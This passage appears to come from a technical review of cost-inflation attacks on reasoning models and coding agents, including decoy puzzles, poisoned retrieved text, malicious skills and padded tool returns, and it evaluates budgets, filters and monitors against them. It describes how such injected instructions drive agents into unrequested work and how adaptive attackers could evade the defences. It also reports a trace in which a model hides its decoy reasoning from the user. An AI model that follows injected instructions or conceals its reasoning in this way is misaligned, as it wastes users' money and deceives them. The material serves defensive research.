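| All-purpose decoy, paraphrased | 9.9; 100% | 0.5; 50% |
| Topical decoy, paraphrased | 0.7; 100% | 1.5; 40% |

The samples were small. The FreshQA test used five questions, and every accuracy figure for MuSR is a multiple of ten, which suggests a sample of ten questions. A rise in accuracy from 60% to 100% under attack is also hard to explain except by chance. The table can show that a defence sometimes fails, but it can't reliably show how often.

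Filtering appeared to work very well on FreshQA, where it cut the context from thousands of tokens to about 200. But OverThink notes that o1 may have already known the answers, in which case losing useful context would not have hurt its performance. MuSR is a stricter test because the answer depends on the story in the prompt. The all-purpose decoy added 346 tokens to the original MuSR prompt, and the filter left 378 tokens in total. None of the resulting answers drew on the story. The filter most likely kept the decoy puzzle and removed the story, perhaps because the decoy's instructions worked on the filter too.

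An adaptive attacker could try to get that result by addressing the filter directly or by presenting the problem as a step that the requested code depends on. In a code assistant, filtering could also remove a helper function that looks irrelevant to the request but that the program needs to run. Each filtered request also requires another model call, which the reasoning figures don't include.

Paraphrasing gave opposite results in the two tests. On FreshQA, it stopped the topical decoy but did not weaken the all-purpose one. On MuSR, it stopped the all-purpose decoy, but the topical one still increased reasoning by half. The outcome may depend on whether the rewriting model treats the puzzle as important information. A decoy works through its meaning, so a faithful paraphrase preserves it. An adaptive attacker would therefore write a problem whose numbers look essential. Paraphrasing should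 work better against DrainCode, whose triggers depend on their exact tokens.

The paraphrases also shortened FreshQA prompts from roughly 8,000–11,000 tokens to 1,000–1,400. A summary this short may be enough to answer a factual question, but code that loses an argument or a function name no longer works. For a code assistant, paraphrasing is therefore practical mainly for comments and documentation.

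### Caching, effort and monitoring

The OverThink researchers proposed three other defences but did not test them as described. One is to cache answers, so that a repeated question does not make the model solve the same decoy again. An exact-match cache reuses an answer only when the wording is identical, while a semantic cache also reuses answers to similar questions. Prompt caching, by contrast, lowers the price of repeated input but does not stop the model from reasoning again.

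An answer cache does not reduce computation on the first attacked request, and coding requests seldom repeat in the same project state. If the cache ignores changes in the retrieved files, it may return code that no longer fits the project. If it checks for those changes, an attacker can force a new answer each time by changing the poisoned text on every call. A semantic cache could also serve other users an answer influenced by poisoned text.

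Another proposal is to use only the user's question to estimate how much reasoning a request needs. As with the output caps for code, this keeps poisoned text from affecting the estimate. No one has published a measurement of how well this works. The closest is from a test that ran o1 at fixed effort settings on five FreshQA questions.

| Effort setting | Clean reasoning tokens | Attacked reasoning tokens | Amplification |
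|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 345 | 4,940 | 14.3 |
| Medium (default) | 751 | 7,313 | 9.7 |
| High | 806 | 10,176 | 12.6 |

Low reasoning effort cut total token use under attack by about a third compared with the default, but a question with the decoy still used more than six times as many tokens as a clean question at medium effort. An estimate based on the question therefore has to set an enforced token cap. An adaptive attacker could then use every token up to the cap, but no more. The cap may greatly reduce accuracy for code, because the difficulty of a short request such as "fix this bug" depends on the files, which the estimate ignores.

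The remaining proposal is to monitor the reasoning with a small model or simple rules that check for signs of manipulation. The published traces suggest such signs exist. One trace includes a remark that the prompt is strange, but the model performs the calculation anyway, and the trace also includes a reminder not to mention the problem in the answer. A monitor that caught this early could stop the call before the model generated most of the extra tokens. It would have to run during generation and would usually need the provider's cooperation, since many applications never receive the full trace.

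A monitor that stops detours in a model's reasoning has no measured detection rate or false positive rate. Reasoning about code also takes detours when there is no attack, for example to work through an algorithm in a dependency, and stopping those would lower accuracy on difficult tasks. An adaptive attacker would make the decoy look like part of the task. OverThink also cites work in which prompting made models write more cryptic reasoning, but leaves the effect on its attack for later study.

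### Efficiency methods under attack

Zhang and colleagues' March 2026 survey includes several methods that make models reason less, though most of the methods it covers were built for harmless inputs. Some train the model to stay within a length budget, some stop it once it is certain enough, and others set a budget based on the question's difficulty. The survey treats these as indirect protection because an attacker can work against the signal a method relies on. For example, a method that waits for certainty may let the model reason for a long time if the retrieved text contradicts itself.

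In *CODE*, a separate team (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) built such an attack and tested three reasoning-shortening methods against it. Their poisoned passages use contradictions rather than puzzles. Each one sets a rule about how many of its statements are true, then supplies evidence that conflicts with the rule, so the model keeps rechecking. The team took 200 questions from each of two question-answering datasets and wrote one poisoned passage per question. The retriever selected that passage every time, and the five commercial models used 5 to 25 times as many reasoning tokens.

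All three methods use prompt instructions that ask the model to be concise, to limit each reasoning step to five words, or to stay within a stated number of tokens. The team also tried a filter that scores passages for trustworthiness. The figures are multiples of the amount of reasoning on clean inputs.

| Model | No defence | "Be concise" | Five-word steps | Stated token budget | Trust filter |
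|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.8 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 14.6 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen-Plus | 24.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.1 |

Every defence shortened the reasoning on attacked questions for every model, and for Qwen-Plus the shortest instruction removed most of it. Attacked questions still took 2 to 15 times as much reasoning as normal. The true amplification may be higher, because Zhang, Jia and colleagues do not state whether the clean runs used for comparison had the same instructions, which would have shortened clean reasoning too.

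The accuracy figures reveal little about how much accuracy a model would lose in normal use if it were told to reason briefly. The attack raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 50% to 75% on the first dataset, probably because the poisoned passages include the reference answer among their conflicting statements. With the defences in place, accuracy ranged from 11 points below the undefended attack to 9 points above it. A model that can copy the answer from the passage has less need for the reasoning that the instruction removes, but it would seldom be able to do this in a programming task.

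None of the questions involved code, and the attack was not adapted to the defences. Adapting it would take little extra work, because it already includes a search that rewrites each passage, sends it to the target model and keeps the version that causes the most reasoning. An attacker could run the same search with "be concise" in the prompt, which would select for passages that override that instruction.

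## Output budgets for coding agents: the SkillBloat experiment

An output-length cap applies to a single model call, but an agent may make dozens of calls for one task. If the cap is *M* tokens and the host allows *n* calls, the task can produce up to *n* × *M* output tokens. An attacker can therefore raise the cost by causing more calls, without reaching the cap on any of them. A session budget limits the total output tokens across all calls. In the SkillBloat experiment, a budget of twice the normal output removed most of the extra cost, but the agents left between a third and a half of their tasks unfinished.

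### Many calls, each under the cap

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, attacked agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to external tools. The attacker runs a tool's server and changes the descriptions and messages that the model reads, but keeps the tool's function names and final result. The new messages tell the agent to call the tool several times and to write a long piece of filler in each call. After the last call, the server returns the genuine result, so the agent can still answer the user. An automated search tries small wording changes and keeps those that lengthen the run without making the task fail.

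The SkillBloat experiment tested six open models on 464 queries from two tool-use benchmarks, with a cap of 16,384 output tokens per call. On one benchmark, the attack raised Seed-32B's average from 950 to 90,298 tokens per query, close to the 98,304 that six calls at the cap would produce. Across all models and both benchmarks, mean output grew by a factor of 66 to 658. The agents both made the long calls and solved the task in 76% to 96% of queries, compared with 84% to 100% solved without an attack.

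The 658-fold increase came from Mistral Large, which generated 57,255 tokens per query under attack. This was the lowest of the twelve figures under attack, and the ratio is so high only because the model's answers without the attack averaged 87 tokens. The paper's abstract calls this an increase in "per-query cost", but the figure counts only output tokens.

Zhou and colleagues tried five defences. A perplexity filter measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict and rejects text that scores above a threshold. The attack's text scored between 11 and 15, far below the thresholds of 39 to 94 that the researchers had derived from ordinary tool descriptions. Asking the model whether its own behaviour looked suspicious caught fewer than 3% of attacks, and so did two safety models that read the whole interaction. The same safety models often flagged OverThink's decoy problems, which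 had passed the guardrails in the OverThink experiments. Unlike in those experiments, the decoy here was in the user's query, and the safety models also saw what the agent did with it.

The other two defences were a session limit on tokens and a limit on tool calls. The attack success rate stayed high for most models even when these limits were tight, because the attack used up whatever they allowed. But this rate only measures whether the agent made the long calls and solved the task, not how much money the limit saved. The bound from the DrainCode experiment, the limit divided by the normal output, also applies to whole sessions. A session budget of 16,384 tokens would have limited Mistral Large to 188 times its normal output. A budget isn't much use unless it is close to what the task normally needs.

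### Skills as retrieved instructions

Agent skills, the instruction files where *OverThink* hid some of its decoys, can come packaged with scripts and reference files. *SkillJect* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI among the coding agents that support such packages. Developers can write their own skills or install other people's from public registries.

Agents load skills much as they retrieve snippets from a corpus. *Convergent Detour Hijacking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages. The agent first sees only each installed skill's name and short description. If a description seems relevant to the request, the agent loads the full instructions into its prompt. A malicious publisher can therefore use the description to get the skill selected and the instructions to change what the agent does next.

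An attacker can hide an instruction more easily in a skill than in a code snippet. A snippet is reference material, so an instruction inside it may look out of place. A skill is made up of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, so an extra checking step looks much like the rest of the file. A signature would show who published the skill, but not whether the task needs all of its steps.

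### How SkillBloat adds work

In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) assume an attacker who controls a skill's instructions and bundled scripts. GPT-5.5 rewrites the entire instruction file to add steps that use the skill's terminology and fit its workflow. The agent still does what the user asked, but it also writes reports, runs checks and repeats work.

The attack first tries 15 kinds of rewrite on each task. Some demand longer output, some add tool calls and some make the prompt grow. The kind that worked best most often reports invented errors, after which the agent retries and runs further checks. Another successful kind spreads extra checks over several parts of the file. The attack then refines the best rewrite over five rounds, using a record of what the agent did. The next version uses milder wording if the agent refused the added steps, makes them more prominent if it ignored them,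 and moves them after the main instructions if the task failed.

Zheng and Chen tested 50 real skills, each with one task, in four combinations of agent and model. The tasks included software engineering, data processing and scientific analysis. Amplification here means the total number of input and output tokens divided by the mean total from three runs with the original skill. Another model, GLM-5, judged whether the agent had completed each task. The last two columns of the table show the attack under the session budget described below.

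| Agent and model | Mean amplification (median) | Completed, clean | Completed, attacked | Amplification with budget | Completed with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7-Flash | 9.3 (4.9) | 76% | 80% | 1.36 | 62% |
| Claude Code, GLM-5 | 5.4 (4.0) | 90% | 92% | 1.24 | 48% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 Mini | 10.1 (6.1) | 86% | 92% | 1.39 | 68% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.0 (4.4) | 94% | 88% | 1.34 | 64% |

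The attack barely affected task completion when there was no budget. The clean and attacked columns differ by one to three tasks out of 50, so the apparent improvements in three rows may well be due to chance.

Each task's amplification figure is the highest from 20 attacked runs. Token use varies even between identical runs, so some of these maxima will be partly due to luck. A follow-up test suggests that luck was not the main cause. Zheng and Chen took ten of the finished skills, gave each one three new input files and ran them on Claude Code with GLM-5 without refining them further. Amplification averaged 92% of its original level. The test also shows that an attacker can prepare a skill without knowing the victim's files.

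In one task, Codex with GPT-5.5 had to sort the entries in a meditation log into four categories. With the original skill, the agent ran three commands, used 38,410 tokens and cost an estimated $0.21. With the refined malicious skill, it ran 28 commands, edited files ten times, used about a million tokens and cost an estimated $5.41. It produced two unrequested documents and repeatedly revised them in response to reported errors.

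Zheng and Chen priced input at $5 and output at $30 per million tokens. At those prices, the totals imply that the agent wrote roughly 700 tokens in the clean run and 14,000 under attack, so input made up more than 90% of the $5.41. They applied the full price to all input, so a provider that discounts cached input would probably have billed less.

Over all 50 tasks, the estimated cost with GPT-5.5 rose by a factor of 3.5, from $133.34 to $464.31. The mean amplification was much higher, at 6.0, which gives a 21-cent task as much weight as an expensive one. The gap suggests that the cost of cheap tasks grew by the largest factors, so an operator with a typical mix of tasks would see a smaller increase in the bill than the mean implies.

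### Stopping at twice the normal output

As a defence, Zheng and Chen put a proxy between the agent and the model. The proxy counted output tokens over the whole task and capped them at twice the task's clean baseline. Zheng and Chen then reran the most expensive malicious skill for each task.

The budget held mean amplification to between 1.24 and 1.39, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks. Of the 200 combinations of task, agent and model, the attacked agents completed 176 without the budget and 121 with it. Claude Code with GLM-5 had the largest drop, from 46 completed tasks to 24.

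Unfinished tasks also cost money. Dividing amplification by the completion rate gives a rough cost per completed task, which was 5.3 to 9.5 times the clean level without the budget and 1.7 to 2.3 times with it. The budget therefore saves a lot of money even after allowing for the failures, but the developer still has to redo the unfinished tasks.

### Why the budget also cuts off useful work

A token the agent uses on an unnecessary check counts toward the budget just as one it uses on the user's code does. The budget would work well if all the unnecessary tokens came last, as they mostly did in DrainCode's outputs. But an agent following a malicious skill may do the extra work before the task or between its steps.

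If an attack multiplies output by *A* and spreads the extra work evenly through the task, an agent with a budget of *b* times the clean output will have done a fraction *b*/*A* of the useful work when the budget runs out. With *A* = 6 and *b* = 2, that is a third. The agents in the experiment completed about half to two-thirds of their tasks under the budget, so on many tasks they must have finished the essential part early. An attacker who wanted to block tasks could put more of the extra work first. The budget would still limit the bill, but the agents would complete fewer tasks.

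The content of the work does not reliably reveal an attack either, because good coding agents also run tests, reread files and retry after errors, as SkillBloat's added steps do. Agents also often repeat work without an attacker. Bai and colleagues found that when an agent attempted the same task several times, the more expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. To decide whether a particular check is necessary, the host would have to know what the user's task requires, which a token count does not show.

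When the budget runs out, a host could restart the task without the suspect skill instead of just stopping. This would limit total output to about three times the clean output if the second run behaved normally. The agent could then complete tasks that it can do without the skill, but some tasks depend on it. Zheng and Chen did not test a restart. They also tried only one budget size, so the experiment does not show how completion would change at three or four times the clean output.

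### Setting a budget without a clean run

The proxy in the experiment used information that an operator would usually lack. Zheng and Chen had already run each task three times with the original skill, so they knew how much output each one normally took. A developer who asks an agent to fix a new bug has no such baseline, and past tasks may be a poor guide.

Estimates made before a task are not accurate enough to set its output budget. Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use on coding tasks. The correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated its use, so a budget based on these predictions would tend to cut off legitimate work. Human judgement did little better. Of the tasks that experts expected to take less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

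Measuring a task once helps much more. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that a single trial run costing eleven cents predicted token use under other task descriptions and effort settings with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without a measurement. Identical runs in that study differed by a factor of only 1.34, compared with a factor of two in Bai and colleagues' tests. But a trial run only helps against an attack if the malicious skill is not yet installed. Otherwise the trial will include the extra work and the budget will be too high. An operator could run the trial without third-party skills, but the agent might then work differently or fail.

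The experiment also lacks clean runs, without the malicious skill, under the same budget. These would show how many benign tasks the limit interrupts, which matters because most tasks in normal use are not under attack. The number may be small. If the longest of four runs uses twice as many tokens as the shortest and the others are evenly spaced between them, the longest is a third above the mean, well within a budget of twice the mean. But token use sometimes varies far more than that, and the runs that go over budget may be on the hard tasks that developers most want finished. Without clean runs, it is unclear how much of the fall in completion comes from the malicious skill.

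### Attacks that stay within an output budget

Zheng and Chen optimised their skills without the budget in place, so the low amplification under the budget does not show what an adaptive attacker could achieve. Such an attacker could run the same refinement process with the budget in place to find skills that maximise amplification within it.

Such an attacker would probably inflate the input, which the budget does not count. Every call produces some output, so an output budget does limit the number of calls, but only loosely. The median step in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions produced 214 output tokens. If the attacker got the agent to write 50 tokens per step, about four times as many calls would fit into the same budget, and each would send the whole context again. A host can prevent this by also limiting calls and input tokens, or by setting the budget in money. Zheng, Tan and Lin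 (2026) recommend prepaid credit, a simple spending cut-off, in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, but do not test it against an attack.

An attacker can also settle for a smaller increase. In Convergent Detour Hijacking, a malicious skill is disguised as a coordinator and instructs the agent to consult other, legitimate skills before returning to the user's task. Liu, Li and colleagues tested it with six models on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. On single tasks where the agent loaded the skill and still succeeded, total tokens rose by an average of 50% to 81%, depending on the model. Many of these runs might stay under a limit of twice normal use. The researchers suggest token budgets and limits on skill calls but did not test either.

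Part of that increase may not come from the attack. In one comparison, Liu, Li and colleagues gave the malicious skill a bland description, and the agent loaded it in only 3 of 89 tasks. Average token use across all tasks still rose by 29%. The way they averaged could explain this. If a task takes 100 tokens in one run and 200 in another, the change is +100% in one order and −50% in the other, which averages to +25% without any attack. Small increases are therefore hard to detect even with a clean run of every task for comparison, and a budget tight enough to stop them would also stop many normal runs.

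*Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026), an earlier attack on OpenClaw, points to a problem with per-skill token budgets. The attack replaces a skill for fetching news headlines with one that requires several rounds of fake verification. The paper proposes token budgets for each skill and limits on the size of skill files, but tests no defence. In the most expensive run, the agent decided that the skill was faulty and abandoned it. It then tried the original skill, searched the web and restarted processes, and its context grew to about 249,000 tokens, compared with 28,000 for the clean task. A session budget would have counted the tokens used in this recovery, but a budget for the malicious skill alone might have missed them because the agent was no longer using that skill.

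## Monitoring and cutting off cost in tool-calling agents

A fixed token budget, like the one in the SkillBloat experiment, stops a task only after the agent has used it up. A host can act earlier by tracking prompt growth and checking several limits before each call. *Persistent Billable State* tests this approach against a document service whose answers an attacker controls. Four limits together stopped every recorded attack, but one of them also interrupted every long harmless task. Model providers can also look for runaway requests, but the published tests mostly assume that the paying customer is the attacker.

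### Why padded text costs more with every call

In the main scenario, the operator has already connected the document service to the agent. Each response from the service looks like a page of results, but it also contains padding and a suggestion to request the next page. The host adds the response to the conversation, so the provider charges for the padding again on every later call.

Suppose the first prompt has *P* tokens and each return adds *T* tokens. The first call reads *P* tokens, the second reads *P* + *T*, and call number *N* reads *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*. The numbers from 0 to *N* − 1 add up to *N*(*N* − 1)/2, so the total input over *N* calls is

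*N* · *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*.

With *P* = 2,000, *T* = 1,000 and *N* = 10, this gives 20,000 + 45,000 = 65,000 tokens. Doubling *N* to 20 raises the total to 230,000 tokens, 3.5 times as many. If the host discarded each return, the model would read only 20,000 tokens over ten calls. The formula omits the model's own messages, which also accumulate, and the discount providers give on cached input.

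A small test shows that an agent rereads padding from earlier tool returns on later calls. The agent had a three-page search task, and some of the returns contained 400 tokens of padding. When only the first return was padded, each of the next three calls read 404 to 407 more tokens than in a clean session. When every return was padded, the excess grew from 404 to 812 and then to 1,214 tokens. The excess disappeared when the host removed the padding before the next call. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so the user would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

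The researchers then ran 243 sessions with six model families. Their most striking figure, a ratio of 14,293, is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call. This ratio is also high in harmless sessions that start with a short prompt and make many calls. For GPT-4o-mini, the median ratio was 35 in harmless sessions and 107 under the simplest attack. For Mistral-Large, it rose from 24 to 4,337. Even these comparisons are rough, because the harmless sessions had a different task.

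At list prices, 69 attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost $0.025. Much of the difference arises because the attack keeps the agent running longer. When attacked and harmless sessions both made four calls, two kinds of attack raised the cost by 19% to 31% after caching discounts. A third kind, which starts with small returns, raised it by less than 1% on one provider and lowered it on the other. A host can therefore save the most by stopping a padded session early.

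### Four limits before the next call

The proposed defence runs inside the host and needs no special access to the model. The researchers tested three sets of thresholds.

| Control | What it measures | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt limit | Input tokens per session; per turn | 20,000; 8,000 | 50,000; 20,000 | 200,000; 100,000 |
| Growth rule | Tokens added since the last call; the same increase divided by the first prompt | 5,000; 2 | 10,000; 3 | 50,000; 10 |
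| Call limit | Consecutive turns with tool calls; calls per turn; calls in total | 3; 2; 10 | 5; 3; 15 | 10; 5; 30 |
| Spending limit | Total cost of the session so far | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Let *p*ₜ be the number of input tokens in call *t*, and let Δ = *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁. Under the moderate settings, the growth rule stops the session if

Δ > 10,000, or if Δ / *p*₁ > 3 and Δ > 2,000.

If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens, a return that adds 7,000 triggers the rule because the increase is 3.5 times the first prompt. The 2,000-token minimum prevents a stop when a very short prompt grows by a normal amount. The relative threshold only matters when the first prompt has fewer than about 3,300 tokens, because above that an increase reaches 10,000 tokens before it reaches three times the first prompt.

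The worked example would never trigger the growth rule, because each return adds only 1,000 tokens. The call limit, set at five consecutive tool turns, would end the session at the sixth call, after 27,000 input tokens instead of 65,000.

The spending limit covers attacks that hardly change the prompt, such as a tool return that makes the model write very long answers. It takes effect after a call has pushed the total over the limit, so the last call can overshoot. For example, at $25 per million output tokens, a 32,000-token answer costs $0.80, eight times the moderate limit. Capping the output length of each call keeps the overshoot small. A host could avoid most of the overshoot by refusing any call whose maximum possible cost exceeds the remaining budget.

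These thresholds would need large changes for a coding agent. In the developer sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the agent re-read more tokens in the median step than even the relaxed prompt limit allows per turn, and the average session included more than twice as many calls as the relaxed settings permit. The growth rule would transfer more easily, since the median step added only about 1,100 tokens of new input and output. But reading one large source file could add more than 10,000 tokens, so an operator would have to base this threshold on the agent's normal work too.

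### Recorded attacks and harmless runs

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against the four controls, which stopped every one at all three sets of thresholds. The growth rule acted first in 40 of the 41. Without it, the other controls still stopped the attacks, but for most attack types they acted two to four turns later, after several times as much spending.

A much simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, also stopped all six types of attack in the replay and interrupted no harmless runs. However, it acted at turn 4.7 on average, after 26% of the attack's cost had been incurred, while a slightly adjusted growth rule acted at turn 2.3, after 5%. An operator who can tolerate the extra cost might prefer the ceiling because it is easier to understand and set.

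To test for false alarms, the researchers wrote 210 harmless scenarios, including code generation and debugging, and ran each with five models. The moderate growth rule triggered in 2 of the 1,050 runs, or 0.19%. Both runs had very short first prompts, and the adjusted rule did not trigger on either. But the runs had at most eight turns and used simulated tool returns, so they contain few of the sudden jumps that a real code repository can produce. The test also covered only the growth rule. All four controls together would have a higher false positive rate, because the call limit interrupts many ordinary tasks.

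An attacker who knows the thresholds can stay just below one of them. The researchers tested this with seven sequences of calls. Six kept growth low enough to avoid the growth rule, in one case by adding 9,999 tokens per call, and the seventh grew quickly as a comparison. Other controls stopped all six, and no sequence cost more than $0.105, which reflects the $0.10 limit plus a small overshoot by the last call. An attacker can still waste about ten cents per session, so the total loss depends on how many sessions reach the poisoned service.

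Replaying a recorded attack cannot test whether the attacker would notice that a session ended early and send smaller returns next time. The six attack types did not adapt to the thresholds even when the researchers first recorded them. A replay also cannot show whether the agent would have finished the user's task, or whether the user would restart it and reach the same poisoned service.

The researchers also ran the controls in live sessions. The controls stopped 23 of 25 attacks before the next call, and the provider's limit on request size blocked the other two. In a separate setup, the controls stopped all ten attacks and let all 20 harmless tasks finish, but those tasks had only four steps, too few to reach the limit of five consecutive tool turns.

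### Letting long tasks finish

The researchers also tested the call limit on 60 longer, harmless workflows of 8 to 12 steps, such as reconciling data and debugging in several rounds. Under the moderate settings, it interrupted all 60 at turn 6. An attacker's session and a long debugging session both consist of many tool calls in a row, so the number of calls alone is a poor way to tell them apart.

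The researchers fixed the limit by enforcing it only when the prompt is also growing suspiciously. The fixed limit interrupted none of the 60 workflows, which is encouraging but weak evidence because they had designed the fix using those same workflows. The spending limit still stopped seven workflows.

The repaired version also stopped all 41 recorded attacks, but these attacks barely tested the repair, because the growth rule or the prompt limit acted first in every case. The outcome would have been the same with no call limit. A patient attacker can now avoid the call limit by keeping each return small, which leaves the prompt limit and the spending limit to stop the session. The paper does not report how the repaired version performed on the slow-growing sequences that the original call limit had caught.

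The researchers also tried a spending limit that rises as the task progresses. It starts at $0.10 and increases to $0.13 and then $0.16 when the host has verified that the agent reached certain milestones. Claims of progress from the model or a tool do not count, since an attacker could fake them. An agent completed 22 of 24 long tasks with this limit, compared with 13 with a fixed limit of $0.10.

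This comparison does not show that checking progress helped, because the rising limit also allowed more spending. All nine tasks that the fixed limit interrupted had already reached nine of their ten milestones, so a fixed limit of $0.13 might have let most of them finish. Caching also complicates the comparison, because eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed-limit run came first, before the provider had cached much of the input. A fair test would give both versions the same spending maximum.

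The figures show that a limit slightly below the cost of a task wastes money. The average session cost less with the fixed limit ($0.099) than with the rising one ($0.113), but the cost per completed task was higher, at about $0.18 compared with $0.12.

Checking progress could still help against an attack. An agent that keeps requesting padded pages would reach no milestones, so its budget would stay at $0.10. For coding tasks, the host could treat a newly passing test as a milestone. But many tasks have no such test, and an agent may need to read code for a long time before any test passes.

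### Keeping, deleting or compressing old returns

A host can also reduce *T*, the amount of text that each return leaves in later prompts. The researchers compared three ways of handling returns on 12 short tasks with two providers. The host kept every return in full, replaced old returns with a note of where they came from, or replaced them with a short summary of the facts they contained. Ordinary code wrote the summaries without another model call.

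Keeping all the old text in the prompt cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or compressing it. The difference in input tokens was larger, at 33% to 46%, because caching had already made some of that text cheap. The tasks had only three tool steps, so the savings should be larger in long sessions, where each tool result stays in the prompt for many more calls.

Deleting old tool returns saved money, but the agent then failed most tasks that depended on earlier results, succeeding in only 2 of 12 cases with each provider. When the host compressed the returns instead, the agent succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, about as often as with the full history.

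Compression has an advantage over the model-based filter in the OverThink experiments, because instructions in the poisoned text cannot make ordinary code keep the padding. But the tasks suited compression unusually well. The agent had to add numbers, sort items or find a majority, and each tool return contained a clearly defined record. Documentation and source code have no such structure, so a program cannot easily identify which sentence about a library function will matter ten steps later. An attacker could also present padding as hundreds of separate facts.

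A coding host could instead save a tool's full output in a file and keep only a short reference in the prompt. The agent could open the file again if it needed a detail. This would prevent automatic re-reading, but an attacker could still try to make the agent open the file repeatedly. The researchers did not test this approach.

### What a model provider can see

A model provider sees less of the task than the host, but it can compare requests from many customers and stop a model mid-output. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a range of provider-side defences in *Chatter Attack*. Their attack puts a short, optimised prefix before a question, which makes a reasoning model express self-doubt from the start and repeatedly revisit its reasoning. On grade-school maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 31.5 times as many tokens as usual. On a coding benchmark, its output rose from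 1,555 to 5,788 tokens and its accuracy fell from 98% to 43%.

In these tests, the user is the attacker. The researchers sent a request to their test service every two to four seconds for 50 minutes, and 10% of the requests were attacks. The attacker had 20 accounts and five IP addresses. The table shows how many requests the server was handling at once, how long users waited for the first token, and how fast the model generated text.

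| Defence | Running requests | Wait for first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Output cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| Rate limit per user | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Spending limit of $5 per account, attacker rotates accounts | 15.6 | 53.8 | 45.8 |
| Blocking by internet address, one address | 7.4 | 36.8 | 60.1 |
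| Blocking by internet address, attacker rotates addresses | 19.3 | 43.8 | 52.9 |
| Detection of repeated text | 9.1 | 39.6 | 58.6 |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | 6.2 | 31.4 | 67.5 |

The rate limit hardly helped, because the attack needs only a few requests and the attacker spread them over many accounts. The output cap worked better, even though it allowed answers about 19 times the model's normal length for maths problems and about five times for coding problems.

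The detector for repeated text looked for recurring four-token sequences and for outputs that compress unusually well. It flagged only ten outputs, because the attacked model rephrased its doubts instead of repeating them word for word. The service banned an account for ten minutes after three flagged outputs. The resulting three bans, among 20 accounts, can hardly explain why the number of running requests fell by almost half. Chance differences between runs probably account for much of that drop, so the table is not precise enough to rank the defences finely.

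Stopping requests early, once they had become too long or contained too many signs of doubt, raised the number of running requests from 17.4 to 26.0. Miao and colleagues suggest that new attacks took up the freed capacity, but the result is still hard to explain. The average number of running requests equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each request takes, so if requests arrive at a fixed rate, ending some of them sooner should lower that number. The result is therefore weak evidence against stopping requests early.

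The reasoning monitor used a second model to judge whether each chain of reasoning was excessive. It missed up to 65.6% of the attacks, and it ran only after the first model had finished writing, by which time an attack had used 10,000 to 15,000 tokens. The bans may still have reduced later attacks, but the paper does not report how often the monitor flagged honest users.

When the attack comes from a poisoned corpus, banning the account would punish a developer whose assistant retrieved a poisoned file, and would leave the file in place. Miao and colleagues mention polluted documents and code repositories as possible routes for their attack, but tested only prompts that the attacker sent. In the corpus case, a provider would do better to stop the single request and tell the host why. The host could then look for a corpus entry that several stopped requests had in common.

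### Detecting loops and lowering a user's priority

In *Breaking the Loop*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built RecurrentDetector, which can act while the model is still generating text. They first searched for inputs that make a model repeat nearly the same text until it reaches the output cap. They found 2,388 such inputs for eight models, and noticed that the models' internal activity followed similar patterns whenever they were repeating themselves. RecurrentDetector is a small neural network that recognises those patterns.

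On six open models, RecurrentDetector classified 95.2% of cases correctly, with a false positive rate of 2.6%. Its F1 score, which combines the share of loops it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.87. If these figures describe the same pooled data, it caught roughly 86% of the loops. At those rates, if 1% of answers in normal use were loops, the detector would stop about three harmless answers for every loop it caught.

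The detector might work against some poisoned code entries. The loops it was designed to catch often repeat the same instructions with slight changes, such as a different table name, and a model writing one unnecessary function after another could look similar. Yu and colleagues, who describe these loops, did not test attacks through retrieved text. The self-doubt in Miao and colleagues' attack would probably be harder to detect, because each round of reasoning is worded differently. As with CodeFast's classifier, an attacker with a copy of the detector could search for triggers that evade it.

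*PD³F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the gradual output limit described earlier with a reputation score for each user. After each request, the server compares the request's running time, memory use, processor use and length with those of past harmless requests. It measures how much the request consumed and how closely its overall pattern resembles normal use. If both measures fall outside the normal range, the user's score drops sharply, and the server handles other users' requests first.

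The score also determines how long an answer may become before the server starts pushing the model to stop. If *S* is the user's current score and *S*₀ the starting score, that length is

*L* = *L*min + (*S* / *S*₀) · (*L*max − *L*min),

where *L*min is twice the average answer length. Suppose answers average 300 tokens and the system maximum is 4,096. A new user's answers can reach 4,096 tokens before the server intervenes. A user whose score has fallen by half gets 2,348, and a user whose score has fallen to zero gets 600. A new account therefore starts with the full allowance, which favours an attacker who keeps creating accounts.

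In Zhang and colleagues' own tests on six models, the system raised the number of honest requests served during an attack by up to 500%. Miao and colleagues later tested it against their attack and found a smaller benefit. On the maths problems, it cut the attacked answers from 13,346 to 6,698 tokens, still about 16 times the normal length, and accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. The two tests measured different things, since giving an attacker low priority can help other users even if each attacked answer stays long.

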